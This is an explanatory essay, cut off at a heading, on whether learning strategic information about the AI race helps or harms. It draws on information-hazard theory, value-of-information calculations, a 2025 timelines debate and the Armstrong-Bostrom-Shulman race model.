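# Is it worth learning more about the AI race? The value and the danger of strategic information about AI development

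## What is strategic information about AI, and how could learning it do harm?

The EA Forum's *AI race* entry defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced artificial intelligence first. The teams may be companies or states, and a team can often move faster by taking less care over safety. Many people outside the race want AI development to go well. They study the risks, test the systems, advise governments or fund such work, and they would often like to know more about how far each developer has got, what it plans and how fast the field is moving. This knowledge can improve their decisions, but it can also reach the competitors, along with their investors and governments, and make them hurry.

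Suppose a research group could find out, with a few weeks' work, whether a certain developer is six months ahead of what the public believes. If the lead is real, the group might drop projects that need two years to produce results, or tell a regulator that there is less time than it had assumed. But the developer's rivals would want this information too, and if they hear that they are six months behind, they may cut their safety testing to catch up. The group has to decide whether the benefits of finding out justify that risk.

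Something similar happened in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models, went inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a public risk report that August, Anthropic had acknowledged a large speed-up but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in a confidential version that METR could read. Its best guess there was slightly under two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible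 that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a conclusion but omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed this evidence before publication. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

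### Strategic and technical information

Strategic information about AI means facts or estimates about who is developing AI, how capable their systems are, what they plan and how soon they will achieve it. Technical information is knowledge of how to build AI. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, roughly divides information about AI development into these two categories. It counts research papers, data and source code as technical, and goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of a company's ethics board as strategic. Its examples leave out how capable a developer's systems are and how much computing power it has, but both are strategic, because nobody could build a system from them. Learning of a competitor's lead can give a rival a reason to go faster but, unlike source code, it doesn't give the rival a way to do so.

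Strategic information about AI capabilities attracts the most attention. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had internal models far more powerful than any they had released. A mathematician at Anthropic had already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

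Another kind of strategic information is how much computing power a developer has and how it divides that power between training new models, running experiments and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation, along with measures of how much research is done by AI and how well the company can oversee its AI agents. Yet Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish. Presumably the company is more willing to publish coarse figures than detailed ones.

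A developer's plans cover what it has decided to build and release, and what it is still considering. Mills's sources described a debate about whether to stop releasing the best models and keep them for internal use. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the leading developers to move gradually towards doing this, because each release takes engineering, legal and safety work that slows down research, and because the income from current products looks small compared with what a company could earn by reaching superintelligence first. Patel also gives a timeline, meaning an estimate of when something will happen. He thinks AI is probably a year or two from doing some office jobs from end to end. METR's finding about Anthropic's pace is also relevant to timelines, since a developer that improves its models twice as fast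 will reach a given level sooner.

Intentions are harder to observe than plans because they concern what a developer would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. If a third developer believes such statements, it learns something about when its rivals might slow down.

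Pachocki and Kaplan also published their companies' records of pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw language model compresses text before any further training. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and Kaplan says developers rarely share such data. The records count as strategic information because they don't reveal how the models were trained. But the line between strategic and technical information is blurry here, since a rival whose own loss has fallen more slowly can infer that better methods or more computing power would be worth pursuing.

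### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, though a false rumour about a rival's lead could cause the same hurry as a true report. Bostrom classifies the hazards by the form in which information spreads and by its effect. Four of the types matter for strategic information about AI.

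An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without a detailed specification. In Bostrom's example, merely demonstrating that an atomic bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build their own. News that an unreleased model has proved the Riemann hypothesis could have a similar effect. Other developers would learn that a model can do this, even though the news contains no training method.

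An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already "known". Bostrom reasons that an adversary has a vast number of avenues to search, so pointing out the promising ones shortens the search. Someone who combines scattered public clues about a developer's lead into one clear estimate may therefore do harm without revealing any secrets. Clumsy concealment can have a similar effect, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. Anthropic's explanation of its redactions carries a little of this hazard, because competitors can infer from it that the missing passages would help them.

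A signalling hazard is the danger that an action will reveal something about the person who takes it. Bostrom mentions academics who avoid a topic that attracts cranks because they fear looking like cranks themselves. Similarly, an institute that abruptly moved its staff from ten-year projects to six-month ones would show observers what it had come to believe about timelines, regardless of what it published.

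Finally, a competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor will obtain information that makes it stronger and so weakens "our competitive position". Bostrom has in mind a firm or a job applicant losing out to a rival. In an AI race, a safety researcher has no competitive position to protect, but worries that the stronger competitor, or a rival it now threatens, will take less care, with consequences for everybody.

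Bostrom's typology shows how information could cause harm, but he does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He warns researchers that thinking about a risk might do more harm than good, because people who get a good idea want to share it. He nevertheless likes to believe that such inquiry reduces risk on balance.

### Asking, acquiring, holding and sharing

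"Finding out" runs together four acts that can do harm separately.

Asking a question reveals what the asker is interested in. Suppose the research group writes to five engineers to ask whether the developer finished a large training run in June. Even if nobody answers, the engineers now know that outsiders suspect such a run, and one of them may mention the question to a friend at another company. Routinely asking every developer for the same figures reveals much less than asking one developer a pointed question.

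People acquire strategic information in several ways. Some get it with the companies' permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public facts such as how the companies used them. Others, like Mills, talk to insiders. Still others use only published material, as Tadepalli did in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), within weeks of METR's assessment. METR had estimated that AI accounted for 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. Tadepalli objected that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and that this extra power explains part of the speed-up.

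The calculation uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress in software is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by about 1.46, while doubling both inputs doubles it. Once Tadepalli allows for growth in computing power, the share due to AI drops below half. This estimate is new knowledge, produced without a leak, and it bears directly on policy because Tadepalli thinks it supports rules that restrict computing power for research. Acquisition by permission can also create new knowledge, since an evaluator with access to four developers can make comparisons that none of them could make alone.

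Holding information exposes it to theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that the attackers saw nothing sensitive, and the March theft looks more like an attempt to get free computing than espionage, but METR considered both incidents near-misses. Bostrom uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for the general problem that possessing information can make someone a target.

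A holder of strategic information can share it with one official or the whole world, and can give the evidence or only the conclusion. Withholding the evidence may not prevent a race, because a rival needs the details to copy a method but may need only the conclusion to decide whether to hurry. Conclusions also tend to lose their qualifications when they are repeated. METR judged that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3, according to a summary by Globaia. On the day of publication, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported in its summary line that the company was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without giving the range or mentioning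 well-specified tasks.

### The research community

Independent researchers, institutes such as METR, their funders, and safety staff inside the AI companies all face this choice. Mills quotes one of those staff, Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September 2026 that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

The community differs from a competitor mainly in what it can do with the information. A developer that discovers it is behind can buy more chips or shorten its tests without anyone's agreement, whereas an institute has no frontier model to speed up. Anthropic also wants its outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company, which removes one motive for wanting the company to win. The information helps the community make better choices about research, grants and warnings. It has little reason to race, but it has a strong reason to pass information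 on, because a warning works only if somebody else hears it.

The community is also not entirely separate from the competitors. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have given it access to models, and it works with the AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. The community gets information through these ties and could pass it on the same way. Safety researchers employed by developers are an even harder case, because when one of them learns another developer's secret, a competitor already has it.

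### The argument against finding out

The case against acquiring more strategic information runs as follows:

1. Someone in the research community acquires strategic information about a developer.
2. The information spreads to people outside the community, through publication, gossip, theft or inference from the community's behaviour.
3. Competitors change their beliefs about where they stand.
4. They hurry, or take less care, or both.
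5. The risk of disaster rises by more than the community's better decisions lower it.

If all five steps hold, the group in the opening example should not investigate the question. The argument applies even if everyone acts in good faith and no technical secrets leak.

Mills's two dozen sources make it plausible that information spreads, but they also weaken the case for blaming any one research group. If a secret will come out anyway, the group is responsible only for revealing it sooner or more convincingly. Bostrom suggests, in discussing weapons research, that information may leak faster as the gap between rivals widens, and that a country may be able to keep secret only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If the same is true of AI, a large lead will be both the most alarming thing to discover and the hardest to hide.

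The developer in the opening example may be six months ahead of what *the public* believes, while its rivals already know where it stands. Firms hire one another's employees and study one another's products. A disclosure might then surprise the public without changing its rivals' beliefs, but investors and governments could still learn something new and press developers to go faster.

Even a competitor that is surprised by what it learns will not necessarily speed up. *AI race* summarises a model in which teams that know something about capabilities run greater risks than teams that know nothing. But *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes how such knowledge can raise or lower the risk, because rivals may discover that the gap between them is too large to be worth trying to close.

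The last step is to compare the harm that learning the information could do with the harm of remaining ignorant. Patel would forbid developers to use a new model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. On this view, a hidden gap between developers' internal models and public ones is itself dangerous, and exposing it would alert governments and weaken the race. Patel gives reasons for expecting this but no measurements, and the proposal assumes a rule that binds the whole industry. A lone research group that publishes one developer's lead cannot assure that developer's rivals that everyone will be bound by the same rule.

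Spreading the argument against learning strategic information could do harm too. The EA Forum entry notes that if rival teams widely believed that ignorance was safer, they might adopt a culture of secrecy and find it harder to trust one another. Publicly describing AI as a winner-takes-all contest could also hinder cooperation and worsen conflict.

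## How much would knowing more change what the community does?

A funder who would make the same grants whatever METR found at Anthropic gains nothing from METR's findings. For that funder, even a slight risk of speeding up a race would outweigh the benefit of the information. The case for gathering strategic information therefore depends on how often it changes a decision and how much better the new decision is.

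The decision value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning it before choosing, compared with choosing without it. To calculate it, the decision-maker lists the signals that might arrive, finds the best option after each one and averages the expected payoffs. The decision value is that average minus the expected payoff of the best option without a signal:

decision value = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[u(a) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a)]

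Here s is a signal, P(s) is its probability, and u(a) is the payoff of option a. E averages the payoff over possible states of the world, weighting each state by how likely the decision-maker thinks it is, and max means choosing the option with the highest average.

### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A applies existing safety techniques to current models, and programme B builds up a new research field. The payoffs are in arbitrary units of good done:

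| | Advanced AI comes soon | Advanced AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 10 | 2 |
| Programme B | 4 | 8 |

If the funder thinks "soon" and "late" are equally likely, each programme has an expected payoff of 6. With perfect information, the funder would choose A if the answer is "soon" and B if it is "late". The average payoff would then be 9, so perfect information is worth 3.

Real signals are less reliable. Suppose a forecast is right 70% of the time, whichever case is true. After a forecast of "soon", A is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 and B only 5.2. After a forecast of "late", B is worth 6.8 and A only 4.4. The two forecasts are equally likely, so the funder gets 7.2 on average, and the forecast is worth 1.2.

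Now suppose the funder starts out 90% confident in "soon". Programme A is then worth 9.2 and B is worth 4.4. A forecast of "late" lowers the funder's confidence to about 79%, but A is still better by a wide margin. The forecast doesn't change the grant, so its decision value is zero. Even perfect information would now be worth only 0.6.

With these payoffs, a funder who leans towards "soon" gains six times the amount by which the forecast's reliability exceeds their own confidence, and nothing if its reliability is lower. A funder who is 60% confident would gain 0.6 from the 70% forecast. One who is 90% confident would gain only from a forecast that is right more than 90% of the time.

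### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

The forecast doesn't make the funder worse off in any of these cases. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general result in 1967: a rational agent never lowers its expected payoff by learning something for free before choosing. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A gambler can estimate a horse's chances from the jockey alone or from all the available evidence, and both estimates can be correct relative to the evidence they use. The puzzle is why the gambler should prefer the second estimate. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high. Several people had made similar arguments before him, including Hosiasson in 1931 and Frank Ramsey in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published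 long after his death.

The proof compares choosing with and without information. Without it, the agent must pick one option for all the cases that the signal could distinguish. With it, the agent can pick the best option for each case, even if that is the same option every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income and can set either one tax regime for the whole country or the best regime for each state. Choosing the best regime for each state yields at least as much income in every state, and therefore in total. The gain from information is zero when the same option is best whatever the signal turns out to be.

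Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions. The information must be free, meaning that getting it takes no money or time and doesn't require giving up other opportunities. The agent must choose the option with the highest expected payoff and must update its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Getting the information must also not affect the events that determine how well each option turns out.

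People often break the rule about updating. Suppose the funder who is 90% confident in "soon" takes the 70% forecast at face value and always funds the programme it favours. The expected payoff drops from 9.2 to 8.0, so the funder would be better off without the forecast. This is a realistic danger with strategic information because people tend to drop the error bars as they pass it on, as they did within a day with METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

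Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger failure. You glance at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and you can judge its direction only to within one place. If it points to 53, you learn that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so a bet on "even" looks attractive, but you would lose because 53 is odd. Wherever the hand points, looking makes the losing bet attractive, so anyone tempted to bet would do better not to look. The example relies on the disputed idea that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

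Ahmed and Salow conclude that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and that looking for the answer before acting is rational only as a way to do this. Before investigating a developer, a research group could apply the same test by writing down what it would do after each possible answer. If it would do the same thing in every case, it should not investigate the question.

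### When others know that you know

Good's theorem concerns a single agent in a world that does not react to it. Developers, governments and evaluators react to one another, so one of them can lose by becoming better informed. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* and trace the general point to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

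In their game, the world is equally likely to be in state A or state B. A defender can guess the state or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses between two moves, L and R. They act at the same time. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's:

| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
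| Defender guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

An uninformed defender would guess wrongly half the time and lose heavily, so it declines. The attacker expects this and plays R, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 3.

Now an AI adviser tells the defender the true state, and the attacker knows that it will. The defender does better by guessing correctly than by declining, whichever move the attacker makes. The attacker therefore expects a correct guess and switches to L, which reduces the defender's payoff from 3 to 2. Promising to keep declining wouldn't help the defender, because the attacker would have no reason to believe it. If the defender had learned the state in secret, the attacker would still have played R and the defender would have got 4, so the loss comes from the attacker knowing that the defender is informed.

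A regulator could end up in the defender's position. If it gains access to a developer's internal test results, it can write better rules, but the developer knows what the regulator can see and may run fewer tests or record less. If the regulator loses more from the missing records than it gains from those that remain, it would have been better off without access.

An adviser's silence can also do harm, as a second game from Mattsson and colleagues shows. The defender is either strong or weak, and the adviser can prove publicly which it is. When nobody can tell, the attacker launches only a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. An adviser who wants to help will announce that the defender is strong whenever that is true, because the announcement deters any attack. But the attacker then takes silence as proof of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's average payoff falls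 to −3.5. The adviser could prevent this only by committing beforehand to say nothing in either case. An evaluator that publishes reassuring findings and withholds alarming ones would create the same problem, since outsiders would learn to treat its silence as bad news.

These games show that information can hurt, but not how often it does. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) shows more generally that in almost any game, some small change that gives a player more information can lower its payoff, unless the analyst restricts which changes to consider. However, *The positive value of information* (Neyman, 1991) argues that the classic examples compare two different games. When Neyman placed both situations inside one larger game and improved only one player's information, that player could not end up worse off. The harm comes when the other players know about the improvement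 and adjust to it. *Positive Value of Information in Games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2002) identifies a class of games in which more information benefits everyone, roughly those in which a single outcome is best for all the players. Two safety institutes with the same goals may be in such a game, but two companies that each want to be first are not.

### The 2025 dispute over timelines

In April 2025 the community argued about whether strategic information would change its decisions, which is partly an empirical question. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Holly Elmore (2025) claimed that most new estimates of when advanced AI will arrive "are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention". Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most capable models. She thought people had known for at least two years that the risk was too high and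 too close, and that a pause would be the right demand whether AI progressed quickly or slowly. She also thought that a plan that every new forecast could upset was probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

This argument can be applied to the funder example by adding a programme C that is worth 7 whether AI comes soon or late. At even odds the funder now picks C, and the value of the 70% forecast falls from 1.2 to 0.3, because a forecast of "late" no longer leads to a better choice than C. If C were worth 7.6 or more in both cases, the forecast would be worth nothing. But a robust plan removes the value of information only if it does nearly as well in each case as a plan made for that case. Elmore believes a pause meets this standard. Someone who doubts that a pause is achievable would give it a lower payoff and still want the forecast.

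Elmore also complained that people respond badly to forecasts. She had seen some give up promising projects that might not peak until 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They treated the middle of a forecast as a deadline, ignoring the good a project would do before it peaked and the chance that AI would come later. Like the funder who takes the forecast at face value, such people would be better off with less information. But the remedy could equally be better planning, and Elmore herself thought a good estimate could be worth making for one's own work.

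The commenter tlevin agreed that people fixate on a single year, but listed decisions that depend on timing. One is political strategy, which depends on whether the current US administration will be in office for the most important choices. OscarD added that a specialist in political communication should lean towards Republicans if transformative AI is likely before January 2029, whereas after that date the Democrats have about an even chance of holding the presidency. David Manheim replied that society needs the same policies for mass unemployment or existential risk whether the crisis is five or seven years away, though he conceded that the politics would differ. Timing can therefore matter much more for passing a law than for drafting it.

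Philanthropists also have to decide how fast to spend. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a deliberately simple model. If the median date for human-level AI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade, and if it is 100 years away, it is best to spend nothing for the first half-century. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommended spending at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated actual spending at the time to be no more than 3%. In most of their cases, the best schedule was between 5% and 15% better than spending only the interest. That gain is useful but not dramatic, and it comes from improving the whole schedule, so the benefit of one more forecast would usually be smaller.

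Career choices are less controversial. Tlevin asked whether the key decisions would come so soon that people who went to graduate school would miss them. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, thought that many people should reconsider their plans because timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024. But he opposed adjusting plans from month to month, and thought many people should still build skills and organisations that would give them more influence in the 2030s. Elmore accepted that career planning was one of the better reasons to think about timelines.

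Technical researchers have another reason to care about timing: if transformative AI arrives soon, it will probably resemble today's systems, so work on those systems is more likely to apply. David Kristoffersson argued that the useful question is what kinds of AI will exist at which times, because the safety work needed depends on the answer. Elmore doubted that anyone's forecasts were good enough to guide such choices. In terms of the funder example, her objection was that the signal is too unreliable to have any value, not that the decision doesn't depend on timing.

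Even the case for a pause may depend on timing. Kristoffersson cited the researcher Carl Shulman's view that campaigning too early could make it harder to win a pause when it would matter most. Elmore replied that campaigners gain political influence by using it, and that people will support a pause after a frightening incident only if they have already heard of the idea. A campaigner needs to know when the critical moment is coming if influence runs out with use, but should start immediately and can ignore most forecasts if it grows.

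Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Elmore that people talk about timelines far too much, but he thought the difference between two years, five years, twenty years and much longer was "genuinely decision relevant", while finer distinctions often were not. Most participants could probably have accepted this, but they disagreed about how much effort should still go into deciding among those broad possibilities.

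### What organisations have done since

80,000 Hours' decisions fit Nanda's distinction. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and do little or no research into careers in other fields. A major reason was that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. In January 2026 it changed the page's phrase "AGI by 2030" to "within the next decade", because it had come to think that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. This smaller shift in its timelines left the strategy in place, whereas the earlier, larger one had helped redirect the whole organisation.

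The funder Coefficient Giving has also acted on shorter timelines. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it lists them first among its reasons for making AI grants faster and on a larger scale. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that as timelines shortened, its grantmakers spent more of their time looking for people to fill gaps that no good application had covered, and closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this. They expected to direct about $1 billion in AI grants from their main funding partner in 2026. Both organisations had other reasons for their choices, so these cases don't show how much timelines contributed, but they do suggest that timelines sometimes change what people do.

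The same forecast can give different people reasons to do different things. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Outreach to students and support for junior politicians who would need years to rise look much less valuable in the 2027 world. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques look most valuable there. Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. Leaving aside how likely each world is, an experienced researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore concentrate on the 2027 world only if they could lower it by more than about 1.5 points there. Forethought thinks such researchers may well meet this condition, whereas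 funders probably do more good in the 2035 world because large sums take time to spend well. It describes these figures as rough and is not very confident in them.

Someone who accepts that the date of transformative AI is uncertain may still have little use for each new estimate. In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) puts the median date at 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Ord had worried that it was too late to write another book, which would need about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its value. If his next-best project would have its effect at once but do half as much good as a book that came in time, he should switch only if news about AI raised the chance of the book coming too late from 20% to above 50%, and very few announcements could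 justify such a large change.

One commenter on Ord's essay preferred to focus on short timelines and gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under two and a half years. The commenter also expected work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AI took longer, and thought work aimed at long timelines adapted less well. If that is right, work aimed at short timelines is a robust plan, and forecasts are less useful to the people doing it.

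### Which strategic information passes the test

Information about timelines could change what the community does if it could move an estimate from one of Nanda's broad categories to another, or across a date that matters. In December 2026 the next presidential inauguration is about two years away, so a one-year change in an estimate can determine which administration a campaigner should try to persuade. A change from 2038 to 2039 would alter almost nobody's plans. The information also has to add something to what is already public. 80,000 Hours based its shift on the inputs going into AI and the speed of recent progress, and needed no developer's secrets.

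Measurements of how much AI accelerates research can meet this standard if they narrow a wide range, as METR's was for Anthropic. If the pace stayed constant, five years of progress at the old rate would take almost four years at a factor of 1.3, and about 20 months at a factor of 3. Knowing which figure is closer could change a hiring plan or a choice of research project. Moving the estimate from 1.9 to 2.0 would shorten the time by less than two months, which matters only if somebody has made a commitment that takes effect at a particular figure. Tadepalli's division of the speed-up between AI labour and computing power also meets the standard, because a legislator could use it to decide what to restrict.

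News about which company is slightly ahead would mostly not change what the community does. Ord recommends spending less time on it, since the leaders may have changed by the time transformative AI arrives. The research group in the opening example could use news of a hidden lead only if it had a long project to drop or an official ready to act on the warning. Knowing which country will lead in ten years could be much more useful, because Forethought thinks a strong AI safety community in China would take a long time to build and would matter more if AI arrives late. But nobody can reliably predict this by looking inside a company today.

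Knowing developers' plans would change what the community does when those plans affect where oversight should apply. If developers intend to keep their best models for internal use, a rule that requires testing before public release won't apply to those models, so a regulator should write one that covers internal use too. Stated intentions are harder to use because they are less reliable. A diplomat who is already 80% sure that a developer would break a promise to slow down may learn little from another promise. Records of what the developer did when slowing down was against its interests might change the diplomat's approach.

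Information about what kind of AI is coming could be the most useful to technical researchers, because the kind of AI affects which safety methods will work. It is also the most likely to contain technical knowledge that a rival could copy, so its value for decisions has to be weighed against the greater risk if it spreads.

The value of this information also depends on how much its recipient can influence. If two funders face the same options and one has a hundred times as much money to allocate, the same information is worth about a hundred times as much to the larger one. Many people in the community would be interested in a developer's internal figures, but most of the value for decisions would probably come from informing a few large funders, regulators and evaluators.

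## Is a race safer when competitors know each other's capabilities?

Information that helps a funder or a regulator may also reach the developers, and the case against gathering it depends on the assumption that they would then take more risks. Researchers have tested this assumption with mathematical models of races. Competitors who know more about each other take more risks in some models and fewer in others. The effect depends mainly on how much they mind losing to a rival, how likely a small lead is to win the race, and whether they can respond to what the rival does.

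### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn independently from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The probability of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the other teams never run their AIs.

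The capability range µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that abandons all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.5, this is enough to overtake any fully safe rival. If µ is 10 and there are two teams, the weaker team could overtake a fully safe rival this way in fewer than one race in five.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

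Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. It becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning instead of losing to a similar rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es. But if it was going to win anyway, the probability that its AI causes a disaster rises by ε. In equilibrium, the expected gain equals the expected loss.

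In the no-information case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All n teams therefore choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, so the gain is εes/µ and the loss is ε/n. Setting them equal gives:

s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

risk of disaster = 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en

In the private case, each team knows only its own capability, x. Strong teams can afford more safety and still have the highest scores. A weak team takes the greatest risks because it will probably lose, so a cut in safety seldom costs it anything. The same balance of gain and loss gives:

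s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1

risk = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1

risk = (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

In the public case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the lead Δ of the strongest team over the second strongest determines what happens. To overtake a leader whose safety level is s, the second team would have to reduce its own to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore be as safe as it likes until these two payoffs are equal, which happens when s = Δ/e. A leader whose lead is larger than e can be completely safe. Averaging over all possible leads gives:

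risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e

risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise

### Two examples with different answers

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and a capability range of 2. Without information, their safety level is s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both are completely safe. With private information, each team's safety level is half its capability. The stronger team's capability averages two-thirds of the range, or 4/3, so the winner's average safety level is 2/3 and the risk is 33%. With public information, the leader is less than completely safe whenever its lead is below 1, which happens in three out of four races, and the risk is 42%.

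Halving both numbers, to an enmity of 0.5 and a range of 1, leaves the no-information risk at zero and the public risk at 42%, because these two risks depend only on the number of teams and the ratio of range to enmity. But the private risk rises to 56%, because the winner's average capability is now 2/3 and its safety level is its capability divided by 1.5, or 4/9 on average.

| Two teams | No information | Private | Public |
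|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Public information is worse in the first example and better in the second because it creates danger when the race is close, while private information creates danger when the winner is weak. A weak team can win only if its rivals are weak too, which is unlikely when the range of capabilities is wide, so private information becomes safe quickly as the range grows. Public information becomes safe more slowly because two teams can still be close together at the top of a wide range.

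Private information loses this advantage when the range of capabilities is narrow. In the second example, a team would need a capability of 1.5 to be completely safe, but the highest possible capability is 1, so every team cuts corners. With public information, a team could be completely safe if it led by more than 0.5, and one race in four has a lead that large.

Lower enmity also helps more when capabilities are public. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level that a leader with a given small lead can maintain. When capabilities are private, it raises the safety level of a team with a given capability by only a third. The gain is smaller because less hostile teams have scores that are closer together, so a team can overtake more potential rivals with a small cut in safety. This partly offsets the effect of its weaker desire to win.

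For two teams with enmity 0.5, the formulas give a higher risk with public information than with private information once the range of capabilities exceeds about 1.67. The difference can grow with more teams. At the same enmity and a range of 5, the risk for two teams is 3% with private information and 10% with public information, while for five teams it is about 1% and 22%. Extra teams raise the public risk by narrowing the top team's lead, and lower the private risk by making a weak team less likely to win.

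In the model, the race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team has more reason to take risks if it knows it is weak, because it has little to lose, or if it knows a rival is close, because it has much to gain. A team that knows neither has an average chance of winning, so its own carelessness would often harm it. Armstrong and colleagues called this an example of an information hazard, and it is the strongest theoretical argument against learning about competitors' capabilities.

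### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

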